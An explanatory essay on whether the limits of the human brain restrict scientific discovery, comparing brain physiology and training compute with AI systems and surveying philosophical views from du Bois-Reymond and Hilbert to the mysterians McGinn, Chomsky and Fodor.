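# Human Brain Limits, Discovery and Machines That Might Understand More Than People Can

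## What it means for a brain to limit discovery

Philosophers have long studied the limits of human understanding, and the topic has recently become a practical one in science. People have made all their discoveries with brains that have a roughly fixed number of cells and work for a single lifetime. If that biology limits what people can find out, there may be truths that only some other kind of mind could discover, whether that mind evolved elsewhere or people built it. Otherwise, a more capable machine might find answers sooner than people would, but people could eventually have found the same answers themselves.

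A neuron is a nerve cell that sends signals to other cells, and a synapse is the junction across which one neuron affects the next. An artificial neural network is a program loosely modeled on this arrangement. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a parameter does roughly the job of a synapse, though a real synapse is much more complicated than one number. Training is how either system acquires its abilities, a brain from experience and a network usually from large collections of data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field.

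The question had little practical importance while only people made discoveries, but that has begun to change. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point to a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October 2026. An internal AI model produced the results, and many came with proofs that a computer can check. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in research, is more cautious about how far this goes, and finds a gap between solving well-defined problems and making discoveries that change how scientists see the world. It still raises the possibility that people will struggle to evaluate, or even understand, the hypotheses that machines produce. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) says this could lead to models that predict experiments with great accuracy but that no human understands.

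### Finding, knowing and understanding

Saying that brains limit discovery conflates finding a true answer, knowing that it is true, and understanding it. These three achievements are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

In number theory, people can find a true pattern long before they can prove it. Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, quotes the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who remarked in 1808 that the most beautiful theorems about whole numbers are easy to discover by induction (noticing a pattern across many cases), while their proofs lie deeply hidden. Until someone finds a proof, which may take decades, nobody can rule out that the next case will break the pattern. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how a scientist comes by an idea, and the context of justification, which is the case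 for it afterwards. An idea may come from an accident or a dream, but its scientific standing depends on the justification. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies this distinction to machines. By the same reasoning, an idea may come from a machine whose workings nobody can follow, provided that people can trace the evidence for it.

Heidari and Mohseni take their examples of knowing without understanding from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Clinical trials can establish that a drug works without showing why. Heidari and Mohseni therefore call a finding "verified" once it has passed the checks that a scientific community accepts, and "understood" only once members of that community can explain, defend and contest it. They distinguish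 verification from truth. A successful replication shows that a result is robust. A proof checker shows that a formal statement follows, provided that someone translated the original claim correctly and that the checker itself works.

A brain could fall short at any of these points. The right idea may never occur to anyone. If it does, checking it may take more steps than a person can get through. If a machine does the checking, people may accept the result without understanding why it holds. A machine that outdoes people at one of these tasks may not outdo them at the others.

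### A criterion of understanding

Understanding is the hardest of the three to define. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022), Carl Hempel, who laid much of the groundwork for the philosophy of scientific explanation, regarded it as subjective, a psychological by-product of scientific work. If Hempel was right, the scientific work would be complete once a machine had supplied a correct and well-tested theory, and whether people felt they understood the theory would be a question for psychology.

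The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagree, and they have proposed a test of understanding that does not depend on anyone's feelings. On their account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations.

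Someone who thinks of the gas in a sealed steel bottle as many fast-moving molecules can tell at once, without calculating, that heating it will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and strike the walls harder and more often. A student who can use the gas law to calculate the right pressure, but can't tell beforehand whether it will go up or down, has a correct theory but does not yet understand it.

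*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ability matters even when the calculation gives the right answer, because theories do not explain particular events on their own. Scientists have to build a model that connects the theory to the event, choosing what to simplify and what to approximate. The theory does not determine those choices, so scientists need a feel for how it behaves. For example, a computer simulation of a star may give its brightness over time without making clear which assumption in the model produced which feature of the result. An astrophysicist understands the simulation once she can trace that connection. Some do this by picturing the star as it evolves, others by working through a mathematical derivation.

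De Regt and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Passing it is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. It suits theories expressed as equations, so it fits physics better than psychology. Visualising helps many scientists, but the test does not require it. To understand a phenomenon, people need an explanation that fits the evidence and is internally consistent. The explanation does not have to be true, so they can understand something fairly well through a theory that later turns out to be false. Most important here, intelligibility depends on the skills and background of the people who use the theory. A theory that is opaque to every scientist alive might be intelligible to later scientists with a different education, or to a different sort of mind.

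Krenn and colleagues chose this test for AI because one can apply it by looking at what someone does with an idea, without inspecting how they arrived at it. In their example, a computer discovers the best battery material yet. The discovery could transform an industry, but it would not amount to understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind it in other settings without further computation. In 2022 they placed AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, in the same category, calling it an oracle, though one from which people might later gain understanding.

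### Kinds of limit

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that the debate over whether human brains limit discovery has gone wrong by treating all such limits as alike. They draw three distinctions.

One distinction is between representational access and imaginative understanding. People have representational access to a part of the world if they can form an accurate theory of it. They have imaginative understanding if they also grasp immediately and intuitively what the theory says. An example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. No one has seen one, but it can be described with a little arithmetic. Each corner has four coordinates, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner. Each edge has two ends, which makes 16 × 4 ÷ 2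 = 32 edges. Similar reasoning gives 24 square faces, and mathematicians can also work out the figure's symmetries and its projections into three dimensions. But they probably cannot picture a tesseract the way anyone can picture a cube.

Satellite navigation relies on an accurate theory of how mass curves space and time, even though physicists find that curvature harder to imagine than a falling apple.

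Imaginative understanding is more demanding than intelligibility as de Regt and Dieks define it. Someone used to working with tesseracts can tell without calculating that the five-dimensional version has twice as many corners. She passes a test very like theirs without picturing the shape. So a writer who claims that people "will never understand" some future theory may mean that they will be unable to work with it, or only that they will be unable to picture it. Physicists already work with theories they cannot picture.

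Vlerick (2017) argues in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that alien scientists with very different abilities might represent the world in ways that people could not follow, but people could still have a theory of the same things, represented in another way. Likewise, a person who cannot read a network's theory of protein folding may still have a workable theory of it.

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish the bare brain, a person thinking unaided, from the scaffolded brain, a person thinking with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and colleagues. They compare this to the senses. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but detectors turn it into something people can read, so whether it is out of human reach depends on whether the detectors count. Likewise, no scientist could model the Earth's climate in her head, but climate scientists routinely model it with equations and computers.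 The distinction is harder to apply when the computer is itself an AGI. At some point a person with a very capable assistant stops being a scaffolded thinker and becomes a spectator, and it is not obvious where that point lies.

Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit is a point beyond which no progress is possible, while a soft limit makes each step take more effort than the last without ever ruling out another step. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, describes both. The brain is limited in the processes it can perform, so there may be problems it cannot solve at all. It is also limited in speed, so there may be others it cannot solve in time. Slowness can turn into impossibility, she adds, because a society that needs a solution to preserve the conditions for research may never find it if it takes too long. She also doubts that anyone could ever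 establish that a limit is fundamental. Every proof of impossibility in physics rests on assumptions about the world that nobody can completely verify, and a long lack of progress does not prove that progress is impossible. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found a hard limit, though it is not evidence that none exists.

The three distinctions combine to give eight different claims that "brains limit understanding" could express. The mildest is that an unaided person finds some correct theories difficult to picture, which hardly anyone would dispute. The most extreme is that people will never form an accurate theory of some part of the world, even with every tool and every colleague they could ever have. If that is true, and some other mind could form the theory, then people must leave some discoveries to other minds. Evidence for the mildest claim gives very little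 support to the most extreme one.

### From "we will not know" to "we will know"

The best-known argument for a permanent limit comes from *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an 1872 lecture by the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond. He observed that scientists readily admit *ignoramus*, "we do not know", confident that they may one day know. He thought they should make a harder admission, *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about two matters: the nature of matter and force, and how physical processes give rise to consciousness.

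Du Bois-Reymond's argument used an idea from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a mind that knows the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. Du Bois-Reymond reasoned that if such a mind had complete knowledge of a muscle, it would understand everything about the muscle except what matter and force themselves are. If it had complete knowledge of a living brain, it would know exactly which atoms move when a person feels pain, but it would see only matter in motion and have no idea why this motion should come with pain. He also imagined someone assembling, atom by atom, a copy of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon. The copy would have Caesar's memories and ambitions, but its maker would not understand how the atoms had produced them.

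Du Bois-Reymond's argument does not depend on the size of the human brain. He granted his ideal mind all the calculating power it could use and concluded that it would still fail, so if he was right, a superintelligence would fail at the same two problems. His main reason was that he could not conceive of any connection between moving atoms and feeling. A critic can reply that such a connection might exist even if he could not imagine it.

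The mathematician David Hilbert opposed the slogan for three decades. In 1900, as Smith recounts, he told a congress in Paris that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*. He was convinced that mathematicians could settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this. On 8 September 1930 he addressed the same scientific society that had heard du Bois-Reymond in 1872, extended the claim to all of natural science, and ended with "We must know, We will know." The day before, at another meeting in the same city, the young logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem, which made Hilbert's plan for securing the foundations of mathematics impossible to carry out.

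Between Hilbert's two speeches, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) made a remark in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* that writers on the subject still repeat. He suspected that the universe is not only stranger than people suppose but "queerer than we can suppose". He gave little argument for this beyond his sense that every systematic account of the universe he had met was much too simple. While du Bois-Reymond's claimed limit applies to every mind, however powerful, Haldane's applies to what "we" can suppose, which leaves open that something else, such as a machine, could suppose more.

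Five views now compete over which limits are real and whom they bind:

- Human brains are too small and human lives too short for some problems, and an AGI free of both constraints could solve them.
- Some answers are closed to human minds because of the way those minds form concepts.
- People can, in principle, understand anything that has an explanation.
- Tools and groups carry human understanding far past what a single brain could manage.
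- Missing evidence and the cost of computation limit every mind, artificial ones included.

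## The argument from small brains and short training

The case that AGI could solve problems people never will usually starts with the brain's physical limits. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on food and learn within one lifetime, while a computer has none of these limits. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) lists the brain's constraints, including its number of cells, energy supply, signal speed and memory, and concludes that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. He thinks systems without those constraints could very likely learn and reason much better than people. As evidence, he points out that ability varies among people and between species, and that machines already match or beat people at particular tasks such as calculation and games.

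Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. What a learner can work out depends on its size and on how much training it gets. (Empirical, and disputed in its details.)
2. Biology caps both size and training for a human being. (Empirical, and well measured.)
3. Machines can go far past both caps. (Empirical, but partly a forecast.)
4. Some problems need more ability than the human caps allow, though no more than a machine could have. (Partly empirical, since it also depends on what counts as a problem people "cannot" solve.)

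Therefore machines could solve some problems that people cannot.

The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Nobody can offer a solved problem as an example, because people solved it, and an unsolved problem may only need more time. The second half of the premise matters too, because if du Bois-Reymond was right about his puzzle about consciousness, machines couldn't solve it either.

### What limits a brain

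A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Its parts are slow, since a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second and signals travel along nerve fibers at no more than a few hundred meters a second. Carlsmith repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that a computer's clock can tick about two billion times a second, some ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and that light carries signals between chips about a million times faster than nerves do.

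Neurons fire so slowly that only perhaps a hundred firings can happen one after another in half a second, which is long enough to recognize a face. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an older statement of the case for superintelligence, concludes that the brain cannot quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer can do many things at once and also run through billions of steps in a row.

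A larger brain would hold more neurons, but it would also need more wiring. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that neurons in bigger brains tend to be larger and farther apart, so the axons, the long fibers that link them, must be longer and signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. Species with larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to cancel the delay. White matter, which consists of axons, also grows faster than gray matter, which contains the cell bodies, so as brains get larger, the cells that do the computing make up a smaller share of them.

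A brain could also fit more in if its parts were smaller, but some are already close to their minimum size. Neurons produce electrical signals by opening tiny protein gates called ion channels, and heat alone can open one. In a thick axon, which has many channels, one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that an axon about 150 to 200 nanometers across has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

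Primates partly avoid these problems because most of their cortical neurons stay small as the brain grows. This is how the human brain fits 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. Rodent neurons get larger as the brain grows, so a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

It would also have to feed that brain. The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its resting energy. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the other great apes, with 20 to 40 billion neurons, already have as many as they can feed, since they may forage for eight hours a day. On her account, human ancestors got past that limit by cooking, which extracts more calories from the same food. Archaeologists still dispute when people first controlled fire, so her timing may be wrong, but the trade-off between body size, brain size and the hours available for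 eating holds either way.

The birth canal is the best-known and most disputed explanation for the size of the human brain. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed in 1960 that upright walking favored a narrow pelvis while larger brains needed a wide one, and that humans evolved to be born early as a result. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) argued instead, in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, that birth comes when the fetus is about to push the mother's energy use past what her body can sustain, which is a little over twice its resting rate. Warrener and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, found that people with wider hips did not use more energy when walking or running. That weakens Washburn's reason for a narrow pelvis, though his defenders reply that a wide one may have other disadvantages, such as poorer support for the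 organs above it. In any case, the canal is unlikely to limit adult brain size directly, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size.

The physicist Stephen Hsu doubts that the cap is fixed even for human beings. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he points out that thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on cognitive ability, and he estimates very roughly that improving all of them at once would give an IQ of over 1,000. That number is hard to interpret, because IQ compares people with one another and there would be nobody to compare such a person with. The estimate also assumes that small effects measured in ordinary people would keep adding up far outside the ordinary range, and Laughlin's limit on axons would still apply. But Hsu shows that the second premise is about people as they are now, and people with edited genomes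 might have a different cap.

Computers face some of the same physical limits. Transistors also become unreliable when they are small enough for a single stray atom to matter, but engineers can add more of them. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a data center in Indiana that Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. That is enough for 55 million brains at 20 watts each. Distance also matters less, because light crosses a 300-meter building in about a microsecond, while even a fast nerve signal takes about a thousand times as long to cross a head.

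How far machines will go is harder to predict. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that each year better hardware multiplies the computing power a given sum buys by about 1.5, spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold, and better methods get about three times as much out of each operation. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold gain each year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. They treat this as a projection of past trends that may not last, and add that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

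### Thirty years against one training run

The other cap is on learning. Counting arithmetic operations is one way to compare a brain's training with a machine's. The best-known version comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used it in 2020 to forecast when powerful AI would arrive. Epoch AI describes her "lifetime anchor" as the amount of computation a brain performs between birth and age 32.

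The calculation needs a figure for the brain's speed, and the usual one comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. In outline, his main method multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an assumed 0.1 to 1 signals a second across each synapse, then by an allowance of 1 to 100 operations per signal. The low values give 10¹³ operations a second, and the high values give 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

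Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, or roughly 10⁹. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty.

As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may well have used more, but developers have disclosed too little about several models for Epoch AI to estimate the figure directly. On these numbers, Grok 4 received about 500 times as much training as a thirty-year-old (5 × 10²⁶ operations compared with 10²⁴).

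That ratio depends heavily on the figure for the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, though it acknowledges that brains do not perform this kind of arithmetic at all. One could count an operation each time a neuron could fire or each time a connection could carry a signal, or estimate the computing needed to model the cells accurately. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and concedes that the question has no standard answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

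| Estimate for the brain | Operations a second | Operations in thirty years | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 50 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, low end | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | about 6 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
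| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, high end | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | about 0.3 |

The brain comes out ahead on the last row, but the figure there is a theoretical peak. It would require each of the 86 billion neurons to fire 2,000 times a second without a break and perform 10,000 operations each time, and real neurons fire far less often. Still, nobody can rule out a high figure. Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second to match the brain at under 10 percent. At 10²¹, a thirty-year-old's brain would have performed 2,000 times as many operations as it took to train Grok 4.

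Carlsmith also warns against reading his number as the brain's "equivalent" in computing. It estimates how much computing would probably be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, which might be very hard to write. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts his figure into about 3 × 10²² operations a year, then raises it to 10²⁴ on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient. Thirty years at that rate would reduce the ratio from 500 to about 17.

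There is a further problem with calling the first thirty years the brain's training. A baby arrives with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and an artificial network usually starts from random numbers. Cotra had a separate "evolution anchor" that counted the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, and that total is far larger than any training run. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much of a person's ability comes from those ancestors. (People also learn from much less data than networks do, so the operations cannot be doing quite the same job.)

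If the ratio is about 500, and if the amount of training determined what a learner could do, Grok 4 should have been far more capable than any human. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. Epoch AI has found that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on GPT-5 overall, counting the experiments that led up to it. Later models still fall short of people on some kinds of work. In a November 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

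Method matters as well as the number of operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, attributes most of the forecast's error to underestimating improvements in method. Cotra expected them to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. An operation in this year's training run therefore achieves about three times as much as one in last year's. If an operation achieves such different amounts in two versions of the same technology, counting operations is a poor way to compare a machine with a brain.

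Machines are still smaller than the human brain by at least one measure. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the low estimate for the brain's synapses. So a machine can have far more training than any person but far fewer connections. The first premise is incomplete because it leaves out how size and training trade off against each other.

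### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three things "more capable" can mean. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, roughly as people are better at it than chimpanzees.

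The physical comparison between neurons and transistors bears most directly on speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while by their account the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They assume, generously to the brain, that a computer needs a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural signal. The machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person and could get through forty years of thought in about a day and a half. They present this as a claim about what physics allows. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand sequential steps.

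In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge questioned whether speed alone would be enough. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. It seems unlikely. The dog would chase, sniff and remember much more than other dogs, but it would be no closer to understanding algebra. Vinge thought that rewiring the dog's mind as well might change the result, but that would be a change in quality as well as speed.

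The example shows that speed and quality are different, but not that people are in the dog's position. A person sped up 10,000 times could keep notes, invent notation and return to a failed idea a thousand times. She could also, as Bostrom argues, use the extra time to design a mind of better quality, so greater speed might lead to greater quality. If people lack only the time to find an answer, an ordinary human mind running faster would find it. Vinge's dog is the right comparison only if people lack some ability that the answer requires, and the argument from slow neurons provides no evidence that they do.

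Another advantage of machines is that they can run as many copies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change given its data. The computers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from all the data. This works because every copy has the same parameters in the same places. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another's brain. People have to put what they know into words, and a sentence carries at most a few hundred bits of information, while copies of a trillion-parameter network can exchange a trillion numbers at a time.

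Pooling avoids the limit of one lifetime. No chemist can also read all of medicine, geology and law, but a group of copies can divide the reading and each end up with all of it. They may then notice connections between fields that no single specialist would see. But developers mostly use pooling during training, and it is less clear how well copies could merge what they learned from long and very different careers. Pooling also spreads only what some copy has learned, so averaging a million of Vinge's dogs would not teach them algebra if none of them could learn it.

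The fair comparison is between machines and groups of people, because the second premise is about the limits of each person while the conclusion is about what people can do together. On Carlsmith's central estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 people's brains perform in their first thirty years, and many universities employ more people than that. Genewein and colleagues account for this by setting a higher bar than most writers do, describing a superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. A machine could easily outperform every individual scientist and still not meet that description.

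### From "more capable" to "beyond human understanding"

Even if all four premises are true and a machine solves a problem that people could never have solved, people might still be able to understand the solution. Finding an idea is often much harder than learning it. Newton and Leibniz worked out the general methods of calculus only in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn them in a year or two. A machine might be better than every human being at finding ideas and still produce only ideas that a good teacher, possibly the machine itself, could explain.

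Hsu goes further than the four premises and suggests that the inner workings of an advanced machine mind may be incomprehensible to human minds, "or at least the human minds of today". He compares this with quantum mechanics. Some of the first physicists to study it, including Einstein and Planck, worried that human minds might not be able to understand the atomic world. Today, he writes, no more than a fraction of a percent of people understand quantum physics well, although many important technologies depend on it. He expects most people to accept machine intelligence in the same way, as a kind of everyday magic. But the comparison weakens the stronger reading of his claim, that no human could understand such a mind, because physicists learned to use and teach quantum mechanics and to predict how it behaves. Humans can understand the theory even though very few do, and the small number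 may have as much to do with how many people study physics as with how many could.

The argument needs a fifth premise to get from "machines could solve problems that people cannot" to "machines could know things that people cannot understand". The premise is that some of those solutions have no explanation that people could follow, however much time, teaching and help they had.

The premise could be true because the shortest explanation is too long for one person to read. A mathematician who read a page every five minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would get through about a million pages in a forty-year career. If a proof ran to ten million pages and nobody could shorten it, no one person could read it all. Ten people could each read a tenth, but it is unclear whether the group would then understand the proof. Small brains and short lives matter in this case, since a longer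 life or a faster mind would let one person finish. But the premise also requires that the explanation can't be made shorter, and measuring brains can't establish that, because it depends on the problem being explained.

An explanation could also be beyond people because it uses an idea they cannot form at all, as a dog cannot form the idea of a prime number. Extra time or a patient teacher would not help. The figures for neurons, watts and training do not bear on this directly. A brain of 86 billion neurons may or may not be able to form every idea that science will ever need, and if it cannot, a brain ten times the size could have the same gap. Defending this version of the argument requires a claim about the kind of mind people have and the ideas it can produce.

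## The view that some answers are closed to human minds

The mysterians are philosophers who hold that some questions about nature have ordinary, natural answers that human minds cannot reach because of how those minds form concepts. The philosopher Owen Flanagan called them the "new" mysterians to distinguish them from older thinkers who believed science could not explain the mind because it was not part of nature.

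### Limits as a fact of biology

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems and mysteries. People can in principle solve a problem, even if nobody has yet, but they can never solve a mystery. His candidates for mysteries include free will. He attributes science to a "science-forming faculty", meaning whatever mental abilities people use to investigate nature. Boudry and colleagues report that he thinks anyone who accepts modern biology must regard it as a "truism" that human understanding has limits.

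The idea is close to Chomsky's account of language. He argues that children learn to speak so quickly because their brains come prepared for languages of a certain kind. The same preparation would make it hard for them to learn a language with very different rules. Chomsky expects that the abilities behind science also depend on preparation that limits them.

Studies of infants support the idea that minds have built-in expectations. Vlerick describes experiments with babies three to eight months old, who look longer at events that seem impossible to them, such as one solid object passing through another. Babies also expect objects to move each other only by touching. Yet physicists came to accept Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. Vlerick therefore distinguishes constraints, which steer inquiry toward some ideas and away from others,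 from limits, which put part of the world out of reach, and the infant experiments are evidence only of constraints.

The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary reason for pessimism. Brains use a lot of energy, and understanding the universe would not have helped people's ancestors have more children, so natural selection would not have favored brains that could do it. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution, because ancestors who misunderstood their surroundings would not have lived long. Neither argument shows much about what people can understand. People learned calculus even though their ancestors had no use for it. Evolution does not guarantee that people can understand everything, but that is not evidence that any particular question is beyond them.

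The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in 1983. He reasoned that any finite mind has some built-in structure that determines which thoughts it can form. The human mind is finite, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think." He considered the idea of a mind without such limits incoherent. The argument does not depend on neurons or evolution, so it also applies to machines.

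Fodor's argument is strongest if a mind can never add to its basic concepts, and he did hold that people are born with every concept they will ever have. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) mocks the implication that Aristotle had the concept of an airplane but never used it. He also notes that Chomsky and Fodor both celebrate the human ability to understand an infinite number of sentences, and asks why these would not include the ones that best state the answers to the supposed mysteries. But an infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out 7. Dennett must also assume that some human sentence expresses each answer, which a mysterian will deny.

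### McGinn on consciousness

Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, gave the view its best-known form. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, spell out three requirements for closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Ignorance of what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because an alien visiting Earth with a far better brain could not observe it either. The obstacle must also hold in principle, not just because people lack time or money. Finally, it must be total, so that people can never produce a true theory of the thing.

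McGinn applies the definition to consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains have experiences. His reason is that he thinks the alternative is to believe in miracles. He then considers two ways people might find P.

People could look for P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, by examining their own experience or by studying the brain. Paying close attention to a toothache teaches someone how it feels, but not how the brain produces it. McGinn argues that studying the brain fails too, because the senses show only things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement of parts would make it clear why a brain feels anything. Scientists can form ideas of things they cannot see, but he thinks these ideas will also be spatial. For example, he says they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining something like an ordinary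 object, only much smaller. Scientists can also infer hidden causes from what they observe. But what they observe in a brain is physical, and a physical cause will always be enough to explain it, so they will never have a reason to introduce P. If both methods fail and people have no other, human minds are closed to P.

McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of sensing a wall by its echo. Anyone who understood the theory would presumably grasp what that experience is like. McGinn thinks people cannot grasp this, and concludes that they cannot have the full theory. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes people cannot grasp what a bat's experience is like, without arguing for it.

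In a 1993 book, McGinn conjectured more broadly that people understand things only by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. This works for water, since molecules that slide past one another add up to a liquid. He claimed that it fails for conscious states, the self and free will. Four years earlier, though, he had denied that free will was a mystery of this kind and had blamed the puzzle on contradictions in the concept itself. Since McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", classified the same puzzle in both ways, it must be hard to tell whether a question is beyond human minds or rests on a confused concept.

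On this view, a bigger brain would not help. McGinn writes that what defeats people is "not the size of the problem but its type." The true theory of consciousness might even be fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He expects future people to fail too, however large their frontal lobes grow, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) lists this general principle among his tenets: "Mind is as limited as body, and has an anatomy too."

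### Understanding a question but not its answer

McGinn points out that monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron. Dennett thinks this example works against McGinn. Monkeys can't understand questions about electrons either, so electrons do not baffle them. People do understand the questions about consciousness, and once they can state a question, they can begin to work out what would answer it. Dennett asks McGinn for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

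McGinn illustrates this view with an imaginary mind of the kind David Hume believed people have, in which every idea is copied from sense experience. Such a mind might notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why. It could never find the answer, because it could not form the idea of a molecule too small to see.

Geometry has a real case of the same pattern, though it involves a set of methods rather than a creature. Ancient Greek geometers asked how to construct the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can do it with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, even though those tools are enough to state the problem. But the Greeks had already solved it by using other curves. McGinn has to show that people cannot go beyond their usual ways of forming concepts in the way the Greeks went beyond the compass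 and ruler. This is difficult for him because he accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection.

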